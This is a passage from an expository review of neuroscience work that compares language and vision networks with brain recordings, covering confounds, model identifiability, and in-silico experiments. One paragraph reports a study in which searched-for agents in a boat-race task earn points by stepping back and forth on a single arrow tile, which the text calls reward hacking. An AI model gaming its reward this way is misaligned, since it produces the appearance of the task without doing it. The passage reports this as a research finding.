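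Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(OASM)) / R²(GPT2-XL)

where R² is the share of variance in the test recordings that a model explains. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 10%, OASM alone 12% and the two together 14%. GPT2-XL then adds 2 points to OASM, a fifth of what it explains by itself, so OASM accounts for the other 80%. In the real data, OASM accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 50% in the sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. An earlier paper by the same group, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had reported 81.5% and 62.7% for the two experiments that make up the passage data.

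Some of what OASM predicts is probably a response to language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic as well as a stretch of time. These percentages therefore do not measure how much of the signal is drift. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that when the splits are shuffled, drift and responses to language cannot be separated in these datasets, so a high score gives no reason to credit the language model.

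Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked most like the brain. For the passages, the early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers extracted the activations). Shuffling therefore inflates some scores more than others, and can reverse a comparison between layers or models.

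### What survives with contiguous splits

OASM's score necessarily falls to zero with contiguous splits, because its columns for a held-out passage are empty throughout training. GPT2-XL's scores also fell but remained significantly above the baseline in all three datasets. So some of its predictive success does not depend on closeness in time, although beating a baseline of zero is a modest achievement.

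A second result from 2021 also held up. Contextual models, whose activations for a word depend on the surrounding text, predicted all three datasets better than static word embeddings such as GloVe, which assign each word the same list of numbers wherever it appears.

Other conclusions did not hold. Models that process text from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, no longer did consistently better than models that also use the words to the right. Much of their apparent advantage on the passages had come from taking activations only at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each sentence. The left-to-right models did significantly better in 51.1% of comparisons with that method, but in fewer than 10% when activations were averaged or summed over the sentence. All of these comparisons used contiguous splits.

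Among contextual models, Hadidi and colleagues also found no significant link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity. The link was significant only when they included static embeddings, which do badly at both. This removes the main support these datasets gave to the idea that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Evidence from other datasets is mixed but leans towards a positive link, especially in studies with longer stories and more data.

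### Sentence position and word rate

Contiguous splits prevent leakage between neighbouring samples, but they don't remove confounds that recur in every passage. Brain responses may change from the first sentence of a passage to the last, or rise with the number of words, and a language model's activations contain information about both position and word count. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate alone. It matched the static embeddings on the passages, rivalled the contextual models on the sentences and outperformed the contextual models on the stories.

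They then measured the overlap with GPT2-XL, using contiguous splits. Position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these simple features significantly improved the predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the regions measured during the stories. The figure for the stories is the least reliable, because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the variance there and Ω is unstable when its denominator is near zero. Large models are also at a disadvantage on small datasets because they have more weights to fit.

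The second baseline also explains an earlier result. In 2021, GPT2-XL with random weights reached about half the noise ceiling, which some researchers took as a sign that its architecture alone makes its computations brain-like. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained network explained. Feghhi and colleagues worked out why a random network contains this information. Its first nonlinear function turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero, so each token contributes a small positive amount and the sum over a sentence grows with its length. GPT2-XL also adds a particular list of numbers at each position in the text. In an untrained network these numbers are random but the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position have similar activations.

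Position is less clearly a confound than drift is. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the neuroscientists who collected the data interpreted this as people building up the meaning of the sentence. If they are right, a baseline that encodes position would get credit for a real language process, because it would predict the same rise. Hadidi and colleagues leave open whether the brain responses reflect position itself, linguistic content that changes with position, or both.

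### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues state that many studies avoid these errors. They reviewed 28 studies that used other language datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. Across all the work they examined, they found eight studies with shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported using them.

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who mostly studies responses to long spoken stories, made a similar point in his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (Nastase, 2025), which discussed an earlier version of the paper. He called the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain errors but worried that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. He listed more than a dozen papers that had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. He also pointed out that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that other researchers had found the link with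 next-word prediction in fMRI from about 100 people.

Two of Nastase's objections concern the analysis itself. The first is about which voxels the researchers included. They kept those that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Such voxels may be uniformly active during all sentences, but an encoding model needs responses that differ from one sentence to the next. Position and word rate might therefore predict responses unusually well in these voxels. The researchers accept this possibility in the published paper.

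He also asked whether anyone had removed slow drift from the fMRI data, since leaving it in would help OASM. The published paper reports that both fMRI datasets were filtered. For the passages, the filter removed fluctuations lasting longer than 200 seconds. A four-sentence passage lasts about half a minute, so fluctuations that last a minute or two could still raise or lower the responses to a whole passage.

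Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends the original findings more directly by reanalysing 243 sentences from the passage data. The scores held up when he compressed the brain recordings to 50 dimensions, which suggests that they do not depend on the large number of measurements. Two other measures of similarity gave broadly similar results. He also tested three networks trained on protein sequences, with much the same architecture and training objective as some of the language models. They scored 0.03 or less, while the lowest-scoring language model scored 0.23.

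The protein networks show that an arbitrary trained network of this design does not score highly, but they do not rule out leakage. Parra used five-fold cross-validation without saying whether he kept sentences from the same passage in the same fold. If he did not, a text model would benefit from giving similar activations to sentences on the same topic, which usually come from the same passage. Training on proteins would not teach a network to group sentences by topic, so a protein network would score poorly with or without leakage.

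Parra also set the networks' position information to zero, and their scores fell by as much as 0.4. He takes this as evidence that sentence structure matters. But removing position information also damages a network that learned to use it, and Hadidi and colleagues identified position as one of the confounds in the same dataset.

### A very strict standard

How many alternative explanations a study should rule out is a matter of judgement. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, sets an extreme standard with a procedure called L-PACT, and none of the 146 comparisons in the final analysis passed it. The pass rule is a product:

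G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

Each factor is 1 if a comparison passes that test and 0 if it fails, so one failure is enough to reject it.

- g₁: the network's activations predict new recordings better than simple features such as word timing, and better than the strongest of a set of control features.
- g₂: the pattern of the network's scores across electrodes or sensors resembles the brain's own pattern more than the controls' patterns do.
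- g₃: removing one candidate mechanism from the activations, such as how unexpected each word is, harms the predictions it should harm more than it harms others.
- g₄: the similarity is large relative to the agreement between repeated brain measurements.
- c and ρ: the result survives the controls and recurs across subjects and recording runs.

Jia used processed versions of three sets of brain recordings and stored activations from six fairly small language models. Two of the sets are intracranial recordings, Brain Treebank (people watching films) and Podcast ECoG. The third, MEG-MASC, contains MEG recordings of people listening to stories and accounted for 134 of the 146 comparisons.

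No comparison passed even the first test, so the zero is not only a result of requiring so many conditions at once. But the first test is demanding, because the network had to beat the best of eight kinds of control. If a network and eight controls were equally good and differed only by chance, the network would come first about one time in nine. Some controls were also language-model activations, computed with the context reset at each sentence or reversed, so they still contained much information about language. Jia acknowledges that such controls can absorb real language-related signal.

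Jia checked that the procedure could give a positive result. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four numbered tests. Real brain recordings from one run of Brain Treebank, used in place of the network, passed versions of the second and fourth. No real recording has passed the complete rule, so it is uncertain whether even a very good model of the brain could pass it with data of this quality.

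A month later, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) reported a less absolute result from the same three datasets. It again used several kinds of test, and this time 67 of 432 comparisons passed the predictive one: 38 from Brain Treebank, 29 from Podcast ECoG and none from MEG-MASC. Averaged over participants, the networks still did worse than the strongest controls in every dataset. Before any comparison with controls, their average correlations with the recordings were 0.006, 0.003 and approximately zero, respectively, and none was reliably different from zero. Because the networks predicted so little, these data cannot show how much of the higher scores in other studies is due to confounds.

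## Whether a good prediction identifies the mechanism

Suppose a network predicts brain recordings well, and the experimenters have ruled out every confound they can think of. It is tempting to conclude that the brain probably works like the network. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The network's activations predict the brain's responses to new stimuli.
2. No confound explains the predictions.
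3. Networks that work differently would predict the responses less well.

Accurate prediction does not show that two systems share a mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although the two work quite differently, as Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*.

Researchers cannot check the third premise on brain recordings alone, because they don't independently know the brain's mechanism. They have therefore checked it on systems whose mechanism they know.

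### Scoring candidates against a known network

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used artificial networks in place of the brain, much as Jonas and Kording had used a microprocessor. The six vision networks were AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional; CORnet-S, which adds recurrent (feedback) connections; ViT-B/32, a transformer built around an operation called attention; and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. With each network in turn as the target, the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers, showed it 3,200 images of objects, and fitted linear maps to the sampled activations from all six networks as candidate models. In nearly every case, the candidate with the target's architecture had different random starting weights, so it was not an exact copy of the target.

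These conditions were far more favorable than those of a real experiment. The targets had no noise, and Han and colleagues estimate that coverage comparable to real electrode recordings would have meant sampling only 1 to 200 units per layer.

The correct architecture had the highest median score at most layers, but at several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored highest. In one case, an experimenter relying on the scores would have mistaken ResNet18 for CORnet-S and wrongly concluded that the system had recurrent connections. This mistake matters because neuroscientists have cited the higher scores of recurrent networks as evidence of recurrence in the visual cortex.

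To measure how well a score separates the right architecture from the wrong ones, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

I = (s₊ − s₋) / (s₊ + s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the candidate with the target's architecture and s₋ is the average score of the others. If the right architecture scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.20 / 1.40, or 0.14. If the others average 0.76, the index drops to 0.03. Because s₋ is an average, the index can be positive even when the method picks the wrong network. For example, if the right architecture scores 0.70 and the other five score 0.72, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.48, their average is 0.57 and the index is 0.10, even though a wrong architecture scored highest.

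The index was higher for deeper layers and depended heavily on the images. Pictures of texture and noise, which Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, separated the architectures worst, even at early layers. The results also depended on the measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is related to representational similarity analysis and does not involve fitting a mapping, ranked the correct architecture first for every target, though some incorrect ones came close.

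Neuroscientists usually ask more general questions, such as whether the brain does anything like attention, and they don't expect any of their candidate models to have the brain's exact architecture. Han and colleagues therefore left out the target's own architecture and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. Scores varied so much within each family that the families overlapped at almost every layer. An experimenter who tested only one or two networks from each could easily have chosen the wrong family.

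They also noticed that AlexNet predicts recordings from the macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. So even if the visual cortex were an AlexNet, AlexNet's prediction score might be no higher. A network's distance from a perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how much its mechanism differs from the brain's.

### Adding human noise

Real data are noisy, which should make the right network harder to find. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how much harder, using human judgements in place of neural recordings because the noise in judgements is easier to simulate. In their dataset, people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million of these choices. For each network, a linear transformation adjusts the activations, and the similarity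 S of two images is the inner product of their adjusted activations. The probability that image a is the odd one out among a, b and c is

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

since a is the odd one out when b and c are most alike. If S_bc is 2, the other two similarities are 1 and T is 1, the probability is 0.58. The number T controls how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan set it so that predictions of the simulated choices could be right about as often as one person's choice matches the majority of other people's, which is 67.8% of the time.

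The researchers then used each fitted network in place of the human participants to generate choices. They refitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices about new images. This procedure, called model recovery, succeeds when the best predictor is the network that generated the data.

With a few thousand simulated choices, the network that had generated them ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

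The main cause was the fitted transformation, which makes every network match the human judgements more closely and so removes some of the differences between the networks. The networks it changed most were the hardest to identify. Less flexible transformations made the right network easier to identify but predicted the real human choices less accurately. A researcher who always prefers the most accurate fit will therefore tend to choose the method that is worst at telling networks apart.

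Avitan and Golan caution that neural recordings are a very different kind of data, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often the wrong network gets the best brain score. Their test was too easy in one respect, because the right answer was always among the candidates.

### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a single trained network and search for others that give nearly the same outputs but work differently inside. They measure the change in output with the loss

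L(θ) = ½ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ the new one, and the average runs over a fixed set of inputs x. At θ₀ the loss is zero. A small change δ in the weights raises it to about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. In a large network, the loss barely curves in most directions, so the weights can move that way without much effect on the outputs. These flat directions make up the "null space" in the method's name.

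A network with two weights, a and b, and the output abx is a simple example. With a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6x. Adding 0.2 to a and subtracting 0.3 from b gives 5.94x, almost the same. A step of equal length in another direction, adding 0.3 to a and 0.2 to b, gives 7.36x. Hessian Null Space Continuation takes a small step in a flat direction like the first, uses a little ordinary training to correct the remaining error (here, to bring 5.94 back to 6), then recalculates the flat directions and repeats. Researchers can also steer it by favouring the flat directions that raise or lower some other quantity.

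The brain score is one such quantity. Huang and colleagues took the vision transformer at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and, starting from the original network each time, steered it once towards predicting IT worse and once towards predicting it better. The two resulting networks scored 0.618 and 0.719, although each still gave the same answer as the original on at least 94% of images. The scores of seven different architectures, measured in the same way, differed by at most about 0.075. However, the steering used IT recordings, so part of the difference between the two steered networks comes from fitting those particular sites and images. On sites and images not used in the steering, the difference was 0.039.

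That smaller figure is fairer, but it is still about half the spread between architectures and more than twice the standard deviation of 0.016 that Han and colleagues found among networks' IT scores. When two architectures differ by this little, the higher score is weak evidence that its architecture is closer to the brain's, because a single architecture's score can vary by as much without any change in what it does.

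The researchers altered a smaller vision transformer to make its internal representations as different from the original's as they could. Changing the weights by 1.3% made the network less similar to the original, as measured by CKA, than any of seven separately trained models or even a network with random weights. The altered network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

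Their memory task gives a clearer example of a different mechanism. A small recurrent network had to keep reporting whether the last signal on each of three input channels was positive or negative, which required remembering one of eight combinations. After ordinary training, each combination had its own fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same when no input arrives. Huang and colleagues then let the search run undirected, and the fixed points disappeared. In the new network, activity kept drifting within one of eight separate regions, mostly in ways that did not affect the output. Both networks did the task almost perfectly, so a neuroscientist could not have told from their answers alone which one stored memories at fixed points.

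Some of the steered networks differed from the original under new conditions. One recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its activity, and another's memory decayed over long delays.

In the boat-race task, Huang and colleagues held an agent's reward steady instead of its outputs. The agent moves around a small square track and gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to circle the track, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off a single arrow, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on actual progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then searched for agents that earned the same points but behaved as differently as possible. Three of the ten searches ended in agents that stepped back and forth on one arrow and made no net progress.

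These alternatives may still be unlikely. Huang and colleagues found them with a deliberate search, and ordinary training seems to reach only a narrow subset of the possible solutions. But evolution and development differ from ordinary training, so there is little reason to assume that the brain's solutions fall in the same subset.

### What scores can rule out

Defenders of brain scores can accept most of this, because they need only part of the third premise. Schrimpf (2020) and his co-authors treat each network as a hypothesis that recordings can falsify, and they think the field advances by discarding the less accurate ones. A score can rule out poor networks without identifying a single best one. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones did. In V1, networks with a first stage modelled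 on known properties of V1 neurons clearly outscored the rest. The third premise therefore holds against weak rivals, but not against the strong ones that matter in most current disputes.

Another reply is that demanding tasks may leave few solutions. In Huang and colleagues' small image classifiers, the share of flat directions fell as the number of categories rose, but it remained large even in the smallest network on the hardest task.

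The remaining reply is that the tests could be stricter.

### Comparing networks with the differences between brains

No two brains respond identically, so it is unreasonable to expect a network to match a brain more closely than another brain does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) turn this into a standard in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. The experimenter chooses a measure of distance and calculates it between every pair of animals or people, then between the network and each individual. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger. To be a complete model of an organism, the network must also meet this standard in its behaviour.

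Suppose three monkeys differ from one another by 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. A network at distances of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.38 from them would pass, and one at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 should fail. But a two-sided rank test on three values against three cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however far apart they are, so the second network would pass if the statistical test were the only criterion. Rejecting it depends on the requirement that a network's distances not be systematically larger than those between the monkeys. Many experiments on macaques use only two or three animals.

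Feather and colleagues report that the best networks nearly meet this standard on common datasets from macaque IT, human fMRI and the mouse visual cortex, where they reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals. The networks fall well short in the auditory cortex, the language areas and part of the macaque frontal cortex. When a network passes, Feather and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset may be too simple to expose the network's faults, and they recommend harder datasets. They agree that data can only rule models out. Several networks with different mechanisms could all pass, because the test does not distinguish between networks that reach the required level.

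### Patterns across brain regions

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) try to separate those networks. They compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second videos. With linear maps, the best models predicted almost every visual region at least as well as one person's brain predicts another's. Several very different models were practically tied for most regions, meaning their average scores fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval.

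Their further test uses the relations between regions. Activity in one person's V1 resembles activity in another person's V1 closely, V2 somewhat less and later regions less still. This series of similarities is a kind of fingerprint for V1. A model of V1 should reproduce it, and should therefore be a fairly poor model of later regions. Here is an invented example:

| Compared with other people's | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
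|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both networks score 0.9 for V1, so they would tie in a ranking based on V1 alone. But Network A's row correlates with the brain's at above 0.99, while Network B's correlates at about −0.07. Network B's features are useful for predicting everything, so it is a good prediction tool but a poor model of V1.

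In the real data, the fingerprints were very consistent from person to person and distinct from region to region. For six of the 19 regions, they also matched the anatomical connections between regions better than chance. No model reproduced the fingerprints as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video without labels, had the highest overall scores but did especially badly on this test, which ruled them out for most regions. For this analysis, Höfling and colleagues relied mainly on representational similarity analysis, because scores from linear maps had already reached their limit.

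The test shortens the list of candidates considerably. But it keeps any model that is practically tied with the best on both the score and the fingerprint, so a model can pass without closely resembling the region.

### Controlled experiments or benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues doubt that better scoring will solve the problem. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score give each network one number for a large set of images that differ in many ways at once. In a controlled experiment, the researcher varies one property to test a hypothesis. For example, an image can combine the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant. People usually call it a cat, while many networks classify it by its texture. Shape and texture nearly always go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can still predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Brain-Score includes behavioural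 data from experiments that varied images in this way, but it averages over the conditions and so loses the information they were designed to provide.

Bowers and colleagues want severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives a minimal version of this requirement: data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was very unlikely to find the claim's flaws. Model recovery measures how often a scoring method picks the right network when the answer is known. If the method picks the wrong network half the time, a model that ranks first has not passed a severe test.

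Bowers and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs and trained a network that classified the photographs by the patches alone. When they placed the patches so that the distances between them corresponded to the differences between categories in macaque IT, the network's representations matched IT about as well as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers contrived this placement, so the result shows that a network can match IT while relying only on the patches, but not that such matches are common.

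Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment on existing Brain-Score data from macaques that had seen objects against unrelated backgrounds. For 168 pairs of images, they gave four networks either the image the monkey had seen or one with the same object in the same pose on a different background. Changing the background cut the explained variance in inferior temporal cortex (IT) by more than half. Malhotra and Bowers conclude that much of the score does not reflect object recognition.

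Feather and colleagues object that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so an accurate model of IT should respond to backgrounds too. This is a good objection, but it also implies that a high IT score does not measure object recognition alone. Running the same swap between two monkeys would help to settle the matter. If one monkey's responses to the new background predicted the other's responses to the old one just as poorly, the networks' poor predictions would not be a flaw.

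The wider argument drew many published replies. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complain that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without offering alternatives. They argue that testing one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field, and prefer to add new comparisons to a shared set of benchmarks. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, want models that predict and explain, and point out that networks often overcome their limitations quickly. Bowers and colleagues reply that they do not want to abandon networks. They argue that researchers should build models to explain vision, and that a serious model should not have to process photographs, since that requirement excludes most psychological theories.

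The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, because a benchmark can include controlled experiments if it reports each condition separately. Matthias Bethge, who signed the reply defending shared benchmarks, also co-wrote the 2026 study of cross-region patterns, which calls for rigorous causal tests and cites Bowers and colleagues in support.

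## Running experiments on networks before brains

Most brain scores come from tests on ordinary photographs or sentences drawn from the same collection as those used to fit the map. It is harder to predict the result of an intervention, in which an experimenter changes the stimulus, the subject's training or the brain itself. For example, a specially designed image can reveal that a network relies on texture instead of shape, which ordinary photographs seldom do.

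Networks can also help researchers choose an intervention. Researchers first test stimuli on a model of the brain, which is called an in-silico experiment, and then try the most promising ones on an animal or a person.

### Synthesising an image for a neuron

The experimenters start with an encoding model of a neuron. They keep its weights fixed and use backpropagation to find how the predicted response would change with each pixel of an image. They then adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the prediction:

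x ← x + η ∂r/∂x

where x is the image, r the predicted response and η the size of the step. Take an image of two pixels and a model neuron with the predicted response r = x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.2. If both pixels are at 0.5, r is 0.55. The gradient is (1, −0.3), so a step with η = 0.5 brightens the first pixel to 1.0 and darkens the second to 0.35, which raises r to about 1.1. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so the computer recalculates it at every step. Some limit on contrast is also necessary, or the prediction could rise simply because the image became starker.

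The search can start from random noise and aim for a chosen firing rate instead of the highest one, as *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* did for neurons in V1. The experimenters then show the finished image to the animal. This is a demanding test of the model, because a search for the highest predicted response also tends to find images whose responses the model overestimates.

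In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network to design images that would drive neurons in macaque V4, one of the first demonstrations of this approach. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reuses the recordings, describes the design of the experiment. Bashivan and colleagues showed three monkeys 640 greyscale images of objects on unrelated backgrounds and fitted a model to predict each recording site's responses from AlexNet's activations. They then synthesised new images, showed each one dozens of times and averaged the responses. These images drove the chosen sites to higher firing rates than natural images did. The researchers also tried to control many sites independently with a single image, but had less success.

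In the same year, Walker, Sinz and colleagues did the equivalent in mouse V1. They recorded from neurons, modelled their responses, synthesised images from the model and recorded again, a cycle they called an "inception loop". Many of the images that most excited V1 neurons contained more complex patterns than the plain edges and stripes in textbook accounts.

A later experiment in mouse V1, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), measured how specific such images are. For each neuron, the researchers synthesised a best image and several variants that the model predicted would also excite it. They made control images by changing the best image in random directions, keeping each control closer to the best image in pixel values than any variant was. The controls evoked only 55% as much activity as the variants, so the model had correctly predicted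 particular changes that the neurons tolerate. The evidence is weaker for single neurons, as the controls evoked significantly less activity in 36.8% of them, and in 20.8% after correction for multiple tests.

### Driving and suppressing the language network

Words cannot be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so for language it is easier to search through existing sentences. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) had five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. They averaged the response to each sentence across the left-hemisphere language network and fitted a ridge regression to predict it from the activations in one layer of GPT2-XL. On held-out sentences, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

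They used this encoding model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text, then selected the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch"). Three new participants read these along with the original 1,000 sentences, which served as the baseline. All the sentences were mixed in random order, so slow drift in the recordings cannot explain the result.

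Tuckute and colleagues ran two further versions of the experiment. In one, four more people read the sentences grouped into blocks by kind. In the other, the researchers used gradients to turn random sentences into new ones, which two people then read.

| Version | Participants | Drive, compared with baseline | Suppress, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sentences, random order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
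| Existing sentences, in blocks | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Sentences edited by gradient | 2 | 57% higher | no suppression |

The effect went in the same direction in both versions with existing sentences, but the drive effect was about seven times smaller in blocks, so its size depends on the design as well as on the sentences. The edited suppress sentences probably failed because many resembled word lists, which the encoding model had never been fitted to.

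Tuckute and colleagues then looked for what the drive sentences had in common. The language network responded more strongly to sentences that GPT2-XL found improbable and that human raters found ungrammatical or implausible. Among the baseline sentences, responses correlated at −0.30 with log probability, −0.35 with grammaticality and −0.38 with plausibility. The full encoding model's predictions correlated at 0.30 with responses to the same sentences in the three new participants. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first three are based on responses averaged over ten people, which contain less noise. Still, they suggest that a researcher with only plausibility ratings could have picked sentences that drive the language network fairly well.

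### A model of the mouse visual cortex

Other researchers build models for general use, so that anyone can run new experiments on them. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict the activity of individual neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. They trained it directly on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, without first training it on a task.

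The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to work out what it can see, and another adjusts for its running speed and pupil size, since both affect visual activity. A large core shared by all the mice turns the video into features. A readout then gives each neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights on the features at that position.

To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts. With less than 30 minutes of natural video, these models reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The advantage also held for five kinds of stimulus absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of randomly moving dots.

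They then ran a classic experiment, showing moving noise to three mice and to the corresponding networks. They compared the preferred orientation of each of about 30,000 neurons with the network's estimate. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning in the model, and 7 degrees for a wider group that made up 43% of the total. Weakly tuned neurons have no clear preferred angle, so the comparison shows little about them.

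Such a model is most valuable when no more recordings are possible. In the MICrONS project, neuroscientists recorded from more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then cut that part of its brain into thin slices for electron microscopy. Researchers can still use the model to run simulated experiments on those neurons. The model also captured something about their anatomy, although it was trained without anatomical data. A classifier given only the model's readout weights identified which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. Cell types lie at different depths, and recording quality varies with depth, so the classifier might have learned to recognise depth instead. Wang and colleagues found that the weights improved predictions even when the classifier already had the depth.

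The model covers only parts of the visual system, in animals that watch passively. If it predicts something surprising about the MICrONS neurons, researchers will have to look for the effect in other mice.

### TRIBE v2 and experiments without a scanner

Meta's TRIBE v2 extends this approach to the whole human brain. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on about 666 hours from 695 others. Three pretrained networks, for video, sound and text, convert a film or podcast into activations twice a second. A transformer combines 100 seconds of these activations, and a final layer predicts the response at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex and in 8,802 voxels beneath it.

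The final layer normally has separate weights for each person. During training, the researchers replaced it one time in ten with a layer shared by everyone, so that the model could also predict the typical response of people it had no data on. In the best of the four test datasets, these predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median participant's own recording. A single scan contains noise and individual quirks, and a prediction of the average contains much less of both, so the higher correlation does not make the model more brain-like than a person.

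d'Ascoli and colleagues then repeated some standard localizers on the model. A localizer is a contrast between two sets of inputs that picks out the regions responding more to one of them. They presented photographs of faces, places, bodies and written characters as one-second still videos, eight seconds apart. For each category, they took the predicted response five seconds after the picture, when blood oxygen peaks, and subtracted the average response to the other categories. If the prediction at some point on the cortex were 0.9 for faces and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for the rest, the contrast for faces there would be 0.6.

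The resulting maps highlighted the areas that neuroscientists already associate with each category: the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area, the extrastriate body area and the visual word-form area. They also correlated significantly with maps from real participants in the same experiments. The new test required no new brain scans. In similar language experiments, the model predicted a stronger left-hemisphere bias for sentences than for word lists, as expected.

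These results are impressive for a model trained mainly on films, stories and short clips, but recovering a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one. The training films were full of faces and places, so the films and the recorded brain responses already contained the information needed to find the face area. The researchers also knew what the maps should look like, so they would have recognised a fault in the model if the face area had appeared in the wrong place. If TRIBE v2 predicts a region that nobody has seen before, researchers will need a new scan to determine whether the prediction is correct. One of the language tests was even easier because the original film was unavailable and the researchers instead used clips from a collection that had also supplied training data.

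Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar material. The first version, *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), beat 262 other teams in a competition for predicting brain responses to films. Its average correlation was 0.32 on a new season of *Friends*, the series that made up most of its training data, but 0.21 on unfamiliar films and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

TRIBE v2's design makes it unsuitable for some experiments. To save memory, the researchers averaged the video network's activations over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about location. If the model predicted little difference between a face on the left and a face on the right, the averaging could be the reason. The model also treats the brain as a passive observer, so it can't represent a person who acts. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using it to screen experiments before scanning, which seems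 sensible. A wrong prediction would then waste some scanner time, but it would not be published as a finding about brains.

### Predicting the effects of training and damage

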